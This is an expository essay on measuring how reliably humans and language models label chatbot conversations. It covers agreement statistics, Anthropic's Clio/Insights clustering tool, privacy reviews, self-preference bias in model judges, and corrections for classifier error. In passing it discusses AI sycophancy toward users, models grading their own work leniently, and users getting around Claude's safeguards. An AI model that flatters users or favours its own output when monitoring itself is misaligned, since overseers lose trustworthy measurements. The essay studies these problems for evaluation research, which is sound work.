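Careless errors tend to come from a few people. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), crowdworkers chose the better of two chatbot replies, and seven workers made all 54 of the choices in which the reply picked was clearly worse. On average, these seven agreed with other people less often than chance would predict. Dropping such workers is an easy improvement. Even without dropping them, the researchers could rank chatbots with statistical significance despite kappas between 0.1 and 0.5, because random mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

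Screening annotators doesn't guarantee high agreement. *VIRATrustData* (2022) had people judge how far users trusted a chatbot that discussed COVID-19 vaccines. It recruited only from a group of about 600 annotators with a good record on the team's earlier tasks. A quarter of the questions were hidden tests, and anyone who failed more than 30% of them was removed, as were annotators whose average kappa with others was below 0.35. Agreement on the two questions was still only 0.54 and 0.48, so carelessness can't explain much of the remaining disagreement. The kappa filter also raises agreement partly by construction, because it removes careful annotators who interpret the conversations differently as well as careless ones.

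Vague instructions produce a different pattern, in which disagreements concentrate in one kind of case. Hicke and Tomlinson, who published a full breakdown of their labels, both labelled 254 of the 300 conversations and disagreed on 97. In 51 of those, the same researcher chose "not completed" and the other chose "completed". The reverse happened once. Most of the 51 had no real task, such as a conversation in which the user typed "Hi" and the model asked how it could help. None of the three labels fit such conversations, so each researcher in effect adopted their own rule and applied it consistently. Leaving out those 51 conversations would raise raw agreement from 62% to 77% and kappa from 0.25 to about 0.47. Adding a "no task" label would have had much the same effect.

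Moore and colleagues did this kind of repair before their final test. They began with 53 behaviours and kept 28 after three rounds of labelling and revision. In each round they looked at where people and the model differed and revised the definitions to address it. This is good practice, but it affects how to read their 0.61. The annotators had all co-written the study and knew the codebook well, so other people using the same definitions might agree less.

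Even careful readers with good instructions sometimes disagree, because more than one label is defensible. The tenant's third message, about a month of chasing and feeling overwhelmed, expresses a feeling, but it could also be an unstated request for help. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's large-scale study, the human reader agreed with the classifier's Expressing label only 35% of the time, mostly because people tend to disclose something and ask for something in the same conversation. A rule such as "if there is any request, don't choose Expressing" would raise agreement, but the conversations would still contain both.

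Adding more annotators doesn't remove this kind of disagreement either. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people continued to disagree about what a text implied even with extra context and more ratings. It also cites Pei and Jurgens (2023), who found that annotators' backgrounds systematically influence their judgements. A panel of seven researchers and a panel of crowdworkers may therefore each agree among themselves and still differ from each other.

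Asking the same people to label the same items again some weeks later would help to separate carelessness from differences in interpretation, because careless labellers will often contradict their earlier answers, while people who interpret the items differently will mostly repeat theirs.

### What a majority vote erases

Most of these studies reduce several human labels to one by majority vote and then score the model against that label. The vote works well against careless errors, since two attentive annotators outvote one who wasn't reading. But it also hides ambiguity, because a conversation that splits annotators two to one gets the same label it would get if all three agreed. In *When Less Is More*, a senior annotator settled ties, so when three annotators chose three different labels, the "majority" label was one person's decision.

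Scoring classifiers against the majority label can lead researchers to choose the worse one. Suppose that 60 of 100 conversations have one acceptable label and the other 40 have two, one of which annotators choose twice as often as the other. Classifier A labels all 60 clear conversations correctly but always picks the less popular label on the other 40, so it matches the majority 60% of the time. Classifier B picks the popular label on all 40 but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong, so it matches the majority 80% of the time. B scores higher, although it made 20 real mistakes and A made none.

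Researchers can avoid this by letting annotators mark every label they would accept, and counting the model as wrong only when its label is outside that set. They can also compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's. Haman's review presents lasting disagreement as a reason to evaluate models against the whole distribution of human judgements. Estimating that distribution takes many ratings of each item, and it doesn't produce the single percentage that a company wants to publish. But it shows readers how much of a reported share depends on conversations that could reasonably have been labelled differently.

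Some projects save money by using only one annotator per item. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained annotators divided 12,980 conversation records among themselves, and one label had 156 options. A sample that large gives precise percentages, but nobody can tell how many labels a second reader would have changed. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that in future rounds two or more annotators label some of the same records.

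### Why raw agreement misleads for rare behaviours

Most behaviours that worry safety teams are rare, and raw agreement on rare behaviours is almost always high. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 conversations and look for signs of suicidal thoughts.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 975 |

The two annotators agreed on 980 of the 1,000 conversations, or 98%. But each said yes only 15 times. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.015 × 0.015 = 0.0002 of conversations and both say no in 0.985 × 0.985 = 0.9702. Chance agreement is about 0.9704, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9704) / (1 − 0.9704), or about 0.32. When one annotator saw a sign of suicidal thoughts, the other saw it only a third of the time.

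An annotator who answered "no" every time would agree with either of these two on 98.5% of conversations, with a kappa of zero. The two agreed with each other less often than that.

The same thing happens with a common label. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), annotators checked whether GPT-4 had correctly identified faults in chatbot dialogues, and on average they approved 86% of its findings. Two annotators who each approve 86% of findings would agree about 76% of the time by chance. The average kappa between annotators was 0.36, which implies raw agreement of around 85%. They judged most of the findings correct, but after accounting for chance, they agreed only moderately about which ones were.

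Hicke and Tomlinson's data show how an overall agreement figure can hide poor agreement on the label that matters. They sampled equal numbers of conversations that the model had labelled completed, partially completed and not completed, to test the rarer labels properly. When they reweighted the results to match the real mix of labels, in which "completed" is much more common, the model's estimated agreement rose from 52% to 72% with one researcher and from 39% to 81% with the other. The second researcher accepted 79 of the model's 83 "completed" labels but only 13 of its 98 "not completed" labels, so by that person's judgement the classifier was right most of the time but nearly useless for finding failures.

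For this reason, *Inter-Annotator Agreement* recommends publishing kappa together with the raw agreement, the number of times each label occurred and the full table of who chose what. When a behaviour is very rare, it is often practical to read every flagged case. Two members of Moore and colleagues' team did so for the two most sensitive labels in a set of 391,562 messages. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts (62%).

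Reading flagged messages can't reveal what the model missed, and the researchers note that people may use euphemisms for suicide, which the model could miss. Their sample of 560 messages has a similar weakness because it has only ten flagged messages and ten random ones for each behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand messages, ten random messages will almost never include a missed case.

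### Do models now match human annotators?

Haman reviews several studies in which models labelled text better than people did. Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT outperformed crowdworkers on four datasets at about a thirtieth of the cost, and Törnberg (2025) found that GPT-4 was more accurate than both experts and crowdworkers on political messages from Twitter. Other studies in the review found that models did much worse than people, for example on ethnographic texts and on how news stories frame an issue.

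Some of the highest agreement figures come from Haman's own benchmark, ContentBench, which tests how well 59 inexpensive models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories, such as genuine praise and sarcastic critique. The ten best models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to nearly 100% of posts, and several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, with instructions to make one main point per post and keep it easy for a human reader to interpret but hard for a typical classifier. The same two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post, and it entered the benchmark only if all three agreed. In the main half of the benchmark, they agreed on 500 of 518 candidates, so the unanimity rule removed few posts. Most of the selection must have happened earlier, when the instructions steered the two writing models away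 from borderline cases. Haman checked all 1,000 labels, but no independent human coders took part.

The 97–99% result shows that cheap models can reproduce the judgement of stronger ones on clear cases, and Haman describes it in similar terms. This is real progress from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT and many early labelling studies, which scored 80% on the main half. Pessimistic conclusions based on that model are therefore out of date. But a company that labels its own logs can't discard the conversations on which three models disagree, so it also has to label cases like the "Hi" conversations and the tenant's third message.

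Many comparisons on real conversations favour the model for a different reason. They compare the model's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between individual people, the same unequal comparison that favoured the FIGS judge. Suppose three people and a model each label a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the people will agree 68% of the time. The majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time, so the model will agree with it about 74% of the time. The model therefore appears six points better than the people, even though it is only as accurate as each of them.

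It is fairer to add the model to the group as one more annotator and see whether kappa rises or falls. In the ChatGPT study, kappa was 0.66 between people and 0.83 between the work classifier and the majority. Adding the classifier to the group raised kappa only from 0.66 to 0.68, so it performed much like another competent annotator. In *When Less Is More*, adding the model lowered kappa from 0.87 to 0.84, which suggests that it agreed with the annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other.

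Models fell clearly behind in some of the other studies. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the classifier's agreement with the annotators' majority label ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on what the user was doing, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.51. Moore and colleagues' model scored 0.57 against the annotators' 0.61, even though it was compared with a majority label, which gave it an advantage. In *WildFeedback*, the model came close to the human figures, with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. But it found only 48% of the cases of dissatisfaction, and a team looking for unhappy users would care more about that than about the kappa.

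In the ChatGPT study, two people assigned 100 messages to standard categories of occupational activity and agreed at only 0.34 on the more detailed of two lists. Adding the model raised the figure to 0.47. Two people and a model make three pairs, so the model must have agreed with the two people at a little over 0.5 on average, which is higher than their agreement with each other.

In these studies, models matched a typical person on several well-defined labels, did better on a few, and did worse on others. Some of the gaps may already have closed, since several studies used small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini for task completion. A better model won't help with interaction quality, because there is no human standard to match until researchers redefine that label. Agreement among people was only 0.13, and it fell to 0.10 when the model was added.

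### When the model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison avoids the problem with majorities, because they compared the model with individual assistants. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with an assistant on 79.0% of the arguments, and two assistants agreed with each other on 72.9%. They think the model was simply better at spotting whether an argument was present, and they give figures that would produce this result. If the model is right 93% of the time and a person 84%, with independent mistakes, then:

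model with person = (0.93 × 0.84) + (0.07 × 0.16) ≈ 79.0%

person with person = (0.84 × 0.84) + (0.16 × 0.16) ≈ 73%

The explanation is plausible, because searching a transcript for a list of possible arguments is tedious and people miss things. But the arithmetic works equally well if 93% and 84% are the rates at which the model and a person give the usual reading of a conversation, whether or not that reading is correct. A model that has learned people's habits of reading, including the bad ones, will agree with them very well. Suppose the usual reading is wrong for one item in ten, perhaps because people and the model both mistake a polite "that makes sense" for an argument in the user's favour. The agreement figures stay the same, but the model's accuracy falls from 93% to about 84%, and a person's from 84% to about 77%.

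The other measures in the study are less favourable to the model. On a nine-point scale of how flattering the chatbot was, the model's ratings correlated with an assistant's at 0.45, while assistants' ratings correlated with each other at 0.22. For how far the chatbot agreed with the user, the correlations were 0.30 between the model and an assistant and 0.42 between assistants, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

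Correlation also ignores any constant difference in level, which was large here. For the ordinary version of the chatbot, the assistants' average rating for agreement with the user was 5.8, not far above the neutral midpoint of 5, while the model's average was 7.5. Both gave higher ratings to a version that the researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic. Either set of ratings could therefore show which version was more sycophantic, but the two sets differed considerably on how sycophantic the ordinary version was.

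To find out whether a model labels conversations more accurately than people do or merely shares their bias, researchers can have someone check the disputed items against the text. The reviewer should not know which label came from the model, and should write down a reason for each decision. Researchers should also recheck a sample of the items on which everyone agreed, because people and the model may have made the same mistake.

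The original human labels are useful for this only if people gave them before seeing the model's. In *Soda-Eval*, annotators scored dialogues and then revised their scores with GPT-4's assistance. Agreement among them rose from 0.75 to 0.86, and the correlation between their combined score and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The assistance may have helped them notice faults they had overlooked, but they may also have deferred to GPT-4. Haman cites an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues (2025) in which a model's suggestions shifted the labels people chose on subjective tasks. This shift can make a model look more accurate than it is.

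## Tests of automated labelling against known answers

Agreement studies need people to read the conversations, and readers who agree may all be wrong. Another way to test an automated labeller is to write conversations that fit particular labels and check whether the labeller assigns those labels. Anthropic did this in 2024 for Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), its tool for studying Claude conversations. In 2026 it let three outside research groups use the tool to study their own questions, and the problems they ran into revealed limits the original tests had missed.

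### How Anthropic Insights works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original system in detail. The outside groups used a version that works in much the same way, described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

A researcher first writes questions about the conversations. Some are open, such as "what task is the user working on?", and others are answered with a number or a choice from a fixed list. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers every question. In the 2024 version, answers to open questions were at most two sentences long and left out names and other proper nouns. For the boiler conversation, Claude might write that the user asked for help making an email to a landlord firmer.

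Software counts the answers to closed questions. Open answers are all worded differently, so the system has to group them first. A small language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups, where the analyst chooses k. It starts with k centre points and assigns each answer to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing.

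Claude next gives each group, or cluster, a name and a short description. In 2024 it did this by comparing 50 answers from inside the cluster with the 50 closest from outside. A large study can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into broader categories. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and in the 2024 version Claude checked the remaining descriptions for private details. The process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

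The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees get no access to raw conversations through this kind of analysis. In safety investigations, however, a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations, according to Tamkin and colleagues.

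### The 2024 tests

To create conversations with known topics, Tamkin and colleagues wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning or theological and philosophical questions. Claude broke each category into narrower subjects and wrote opening messages for them, randomly varying the length, tone and language. It then continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations, divided evenly among 15 languages.

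Clio summarised and clustered these conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 categories and had Claude assign each cluster to the best match. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy by language ranged from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 troubling topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between topics such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

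The 94% is good evidence that the system can count broad topics when each conversation clearly has one. Real conversations are harder to label. Claude wrote each test conversation to fit a single subject, so few would have drifted between subjects, such as from a landlord's email to feeling overwhelmed. Claude models also did the labelling, and they may share tendencies with the model that wrote the text. Clio was also given the correct categories, which helped. When it had to create its own, it put many questions about geopolitics in a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

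The researchers therefore also read 200 real conversations, half of them random and half flagged by safety software, and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. The errors were mostly in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock being placed among business case studies.

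These checks tested labels for what conversations were about. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic warns that nobody had validated questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, and that researchers should not cite the published accuracy figures for them. The 94% accuracy figure therefore doesn't show that measurements such as Anthropic's 9% rate of sycophancy are reliable.

One of the 2024 checks tested something closer to a judgement about behaviour. People and Claude both rated the 200 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. A rank correlation compares only the order of the conversations, so it doesn't show whether one set of ratings was consistently higher than the other. Half the sample came from flagged conversations, which probably raised the correlation because clear extremes are easy to put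 in order.

A known-answer test for behaviour would be harder to build than the test for topics. A model told to write about pensions will nearly always do so, but one told to flatter may do it in one reply and not in the next. Whether a reply counts as flattery also depends on the definition. People would have to check the test conversations before anyone could treat the labels as known.

### A pilot with outside researchers

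The pilot covered these untested kinds of question. A group at Stanford studied how people collaborate with Claude, including who directs the work, and a group at Oxford studied how users feel and how that relates to Claude's behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much time Claude Code saves programmers. Each group received results from its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

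Results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions. Anthropic says its own staff revise a question many times over several weeks for this reason. The outside groups could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text.

Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat containing more casual and creative use. Tamkin and colleagues found, for example, that many WildChat users wanted prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. A question about how far the user relies on the answer might produce sensible categories for image prompts but odd ones for legal advice, and a trial on WildChat would test it on much less legal advice.

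Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before release. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one Oxford question because the staff strongly suspected that its bad phrasing had made the descriptions misleading. Reviewers can catch a bad question this way when the output looks wrong, but they would probably have missed one that produced plausible and equally mistaken descriptions, because they could not see the underlying conversations.

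The same review altered or removed a few clusters for other reasons, mostly because they described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Across the three studies, this affected between 3% and 4.3% of conversations. These changes matter little for most purposes, but anyone who uses the released data to estimate misuse will miss some of it.

### Forced answers and alarming descriptions

In its guidance for the three groups, Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question even when the conversation offers no basis for an answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about a user's attitude to running and might conclude that the user dislikes it because they asked for book recommendations, and reading is a stationary activity.

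Forced answers do the most damage when the question is about faults. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to label what Claude did wrong in each of 1,000 conversations, and it did something wrong in 20. If the labeller can't answer "nothing", all 1,000 will end up in clusters that describe a fault. The boiler conversation might join a cluster about failing to explore the user's distress, even though the model responded with sympathy and a useful suggestion.

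Anthropic's remedy is to add an option such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier select the relevant conversations first. Either is much better than forcing an answer, though the researcher still has to define what counts as notable. Anthropic observes that Claude tends to name even minor issues, so if the definition is vague, Claude may rarely choose "nothing notable".

Cluster descriptions can also make ordinary behaviour sound alarming. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user may become "uncritical sycophancy". Part of the cause is that Anthropic, in its prompt for naming clusters, tells Claude that names describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This preference makes sense for a safety team that would rather read some false alarms than miss a real danger, but it biases measurements of how often Claude misbehaves.

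The exaggeration can build up in stages. In 2024, summaries of long conversations emphasised the more harmful requests. Claude then names each cluster from those summaries, and the name tends to reflect the worst cases. A reader who sees that 2% of conversations are in a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" may picture 2% of users receiving shameless flattery, when most of those conversations contain something milder.

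### Clusters that change between runs

Running the tool twice on the same conversations produces different clusters, because Claude words its answers a little differently each time and the boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Tamkin and colleagues describe the variety of conversations as continuous, without clear gaps between types, but k-means has to divide them somewhere.

Cluster size is an unreliable measure of how common a behaviour is. Suppose that 6% of users complain about the model's mistakes and 4% complain about its speed. If Claude describes the first complaint in three different ways, k-means may split it into three clusters of 2% each, making speed look like the most common complaint. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so one cluster can contain several unrelated behaviours.

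Each conversation goes into only one cluster for a given question, which is a further problem when a conversation covers several topics. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations did so in May 2026. If the question is about the user's task, the boiler conversation will probably count as help with an email, and the tenant's distress will not be counted. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that people mostly disclose feelings while asking for something, so this rule could hide a lot of emotional conversation. Researchers would capture it if they thought to ask a separate question about feelings.

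Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories for estimating how common something is. Open clusters can then help explain what each category contains, and they are also good for finding things nobody thought to look for. In 2024, for example, Clio's clusters helped staff discover that a safety classifier was wrongly flagging conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

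Using fixed categories keeps their boundaries from shifting, but a classifier that mistakes warmth for sycophancy will still give about the same wrong percentage on every run.

### Privacy and the need to check

Reading a few dozen conversations would probably have settled whether the Oxford question was at fault, but there are good reasons not to read them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and few expect a researcher to read about them. In a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% after the summary step, and they found no such information in the final cluster descriptions. They also note that human review can expose reviewers to distressing material.

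A Claude model made these privacy judgements, so the team also tested it against known answers. They inserted invented private details into some harmless descriptions and left others unchanged. The model classified 98% of the 1,237 examples correctly.

Descriptions may still reveal more than intended. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack meant to extract private information from a system like Clio. For the pilot, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from the data it planned to release. The team identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. This will make the data safer, but it will also make it harder to study rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers most want to know about.

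The case for reading some conversations is that nobody can otherwise tell whether the published numbers are right. Outsiders are asked to trust a company's model to assess that company's product, and there is no earlier accuracy figure for behaviour or emotion. Conversations can be read without giving them to outsiders. The 2024 checks relied on people reading 200 real conversations, and a few authorised staff already have access for limited purposes.

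A reasonable compromise would be for those staff to label a few hundred conversations using the outside researcher's definitions, and to release only a table comparing their labels with Claude's. The table would reveal almost nothing about any one user, but the staff would still be reading conversations whose authors never agreed to this particular study, and they would work for the company being examined. Asking users to volunteer their conversations would solve the consent problem, but volunteers may have less to hide than other users. Of these options, having staff label a small sample seems best for questions about behaviour and emotion, where a check is most needed.

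### Does a model go easy on itself?

Anthropic Insights uses Claude to assess conversations in which Claude was the assistant. If models favour their own work, a bias researchers call self-preference, the measured rates of bad behaviour could be too low. Researchers have mostly studied self-preference by having models grade answers, which is a slightly different task from labelling logs.

A model may rate its own answer higher out of favouritism or because the answer is better, and the two are hard to tell apart. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated them by using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a test. They looked only at answers that had failed a criterion and recorded how often a model wrongly passed them. They then divided a model's rate of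 wrong passes for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. For health advice, which a computer cannot check, they used the majority view of five models as the reference.

| Judge | Following instructions | Programs | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |

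The figures for following instructions are too uncertain to show favouritism in any of these three models. GPT-5's ratio for programs is very large even though 97% of its verdicts were right overall, so a large ratio can occur with few mistakes. Both Claude models favoured their own programs, and neither clearly favoured its own health advice. The health result may slightly understate their favouritism, since Claude Sonnet was one of the five models that supplied the reference.

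Pombal and colleagues found more favouritism, across all the judges, on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit, and more on communication than on accuracy. Both findings are worrying for anyone measuring sycophancy, because it is a fault of communication. A panel of models from different companies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Newer models also favour their own output on some measures but not on others. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model score and rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other models did, but scored them only 0.02 points higher on a scale from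 0 to 5. In simulated consultations with patients, it scored its own conversations lower than the other models did.

A labeller that works through a log labels or scores each conversation without comparing it with a rival's. The scores are therefore more relevant here than the ranks, and for Claude they are fairly reassuring. But the study has no doctors' ratings, so it can't show which models were closer to the truth.

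Several studies suggest that much apparent favouritism has other causes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests could count a strong model as biased when it correctly preferred its own, better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same problem for models that judge others from their own family, as when one version of Claude labels another's conversations. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own family.

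Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove both writing style and quality from the comparison. They had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, rather than write anything, and repeat the task 30 times. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Two judges gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After the researchers excluded those judges and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the advantage for a model's own selections was 0.003 points.

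Telling the judges whose work it was had a much larger effect. All ten judges scored the same selections higher when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model", by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true. By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models, favouritism fell very slightly. Perhaps "your own" is a stronger cue than a product name, or a cue matters less when a judge can see all the answers side by side.

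This is relevant to Anthropic's tool because the 2024 prompt begins by describing the conversation to the labeller as one between a user and "Claude, an AI assistant". The prompt uses the name but doesn't say "you", so neither experiment shows what effect the name has. Anthropic could test this without anyone reading a conversation, by running the same questions once with the name and once with a neutral phrase such as "an assistant", then comparing the totals. Anthropic could also run another company's open model on its own servers as a second labeller.

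Anthropic reports that its tool is currently biased towards finding too many problems. Favouritism might offset some of this bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### Validating labels without a benchmark

A method from economics might allow some checking without human readers. Economists use language models to label company reports and news, and often have no human labels they trust. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes testing a label by having a model write a new passage from it. If "negative" is a good label for a passage, a model asked to write a negative passage on the same subject should produce something similar to the original.

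The test compares the original passage with many generated ones, using embeddings to measure similarity:

score = average similarity between the original and each text generated from its label

To find out how high the score should be, Hansen treats a generated text as if it were the original and scores it the same way. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect when the label is right. If the real passage scores below the bottom 5% of that range, the label fails.

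Two further conditions are meant to rule out a model that is only consistent with itself. Backtranslation requires the model to assign at least 90% of the generated texts the label they were written from. Separation requires texts written from different labels to be distinguishable.

In one of Hansen's examples, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the label "negative" to a passage from a bank's annual report about the risks of an economic downturn. All 100 passages generated as "negative" were also labelled negative. The original passage scored 0.623 against a threshold of 0.620, so its label narrowly passed.

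Hansen tested five passages in all. Labels of positive, neutral or negative passed for all five. With five labels instead of three, two passages failed because the model labelled its own "mostly negative" texts correctly only 5–7% of the time. Labels for whether a passage was clear or vague failed for three of the five. In one case the failed label was clearly wrong, as it claimed that the bank's passage discussed investments. Hansen considered some other labels that failed sensible.

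Hansen then compared the method with human labels on sentences from financial news. Where the human annotators had all agreed, their labels matched the model's 92% of the time, while the new test accepted 82% of the model's labels. Where they had agreed less, the figures were 65% and 68%. The test probably rejects a fair number of correct labels, since it rejected 18% of the model's labels on the unanimous sentences, where only 8% differed from the human labels. For some sentences that people had labelled neutral, the test accepted the model's judgement that the news would matter to investors. Hansen regards these as cases where the model detected something that people missed, but the model could equally have been wrong in a consistent way.

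The separation test is also weaker than it looks. To set its threshold, Hansen repeatedly generates new texts from the same two labels and measures how similar they are. The observed similarity will nearly always fall within that range, whether or not the labels are distinct. In the five-label version of the bank example, "negative" and "mostly negative" texts had an average similarity of 0.639 and passed the test. The original text needed a similarity of only 0.606 to count as negative, so a typical "mostly negative" text would also have qualified. Comparing the similarity between labels with the similarity within one label would be a better test.

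Hansen accepts that one kind of error would escape all the checks: a model could reverse the labels both when it reads and when it writes. She considers this very unlikely. A more realistic danger for chatbot research is that the model misunderstands a label in the same way when reading and writing. Suppose a model treats "sycophantic" as meaning "warm". It will label the sympathetic reply to the tenant sycophantic, write warm replies when asked for sycophantic ones, and label those sycophantic too. Its "non-sycophantic" replies will be cold and easy to tell apart from the warm ones. The label will pass every check even though it measures warmth instead of sycophancy.

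Hansen notes that a model may refuse to write the hate speech it is supposed to detect, and the same could happen with conversations about suicide. Another problem is that embeddings depend strongly on subject matter, so two emails about boilers may have similar embeddings even if they treat the user very differently.

The method is attractive for chatbot logs mainly because it protects privacy. A company could run it on its own servers and publish only the share of labels that passed. That share would help researchers find vague questions and overly fine scales. To catch a misunderstanding like the one about warmth, they would still need examples whose labels people had settled in advance, such as the pairs of equally warm replies in FIGS, where only one reply endorses a mistaken user.

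## Statistical analysis: how labelling errors distort results and how to correct them

Researchers can measure how often a classifier errs by comparing its labels with those people have already agreed on for some conversations. They can then calculate how those errors change a published percentage. A classifier that is right 99% of the time can make a rare behaviour look ten times more common than it is, or make two models that behave identically appear to differ.

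### How a small error rate swamps a rare behaviour

The conversations that a classifier flags are a mixture of true cases and false alarms, so the share it reports has two parts:

observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The distress classifier in the first section had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 87.5%, and the true share was 20%. The formula gives 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.25, which matches the classifier's 25% estimate.

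Suppose now that only 0.1% of conversations show signs of distress and that the classifier is much better, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 conversations there are 100 true cases, and the classifier finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 99,900 conversations (1%). In total it flags 1,089 conversations, a rate of about 1.09%. Only 90 of these are true cases, so its precision is about 8%.

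The direction of the error depends on how common the behaviour is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that there is a break-even rate at which missed cases and false alarms cancel out. For this classifier, that rate is about 9%. The classifier overstates the frequency of behaviours rarer than that and understates the frequency of more common ones. Nearly all the behaviours that worry safety teams occur at rates far below 9%.

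### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can rearrange the formula to get the prevalence back:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same derivation for language models. For the rare case, the correction gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

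The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the true specificity is 98.9%, the classifier will flag about 1.19% of conversations. An analyst who assumes 99% will correct this to 0.21%, twice the true rate. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the same assumption gives a corrected rate slightly below zero. To estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 40,000 conversations that contain no distress.

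Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points. Its estimate of the model's specificity came from 94 pairs of points, of which the model labelled 91 correctly. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable when estimating something common, but it would make an estimate of a rare behaviour meaningless. The researchers carried it through to their final intervals. They also had to assume that error rates measured on pairs involving an AI reviewer held for pairs of human reviewers, which they call plausible but untested.

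The correction also fails when a classifier finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and in one part of the study it reported none. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate can't be above zero, however many defects there are.

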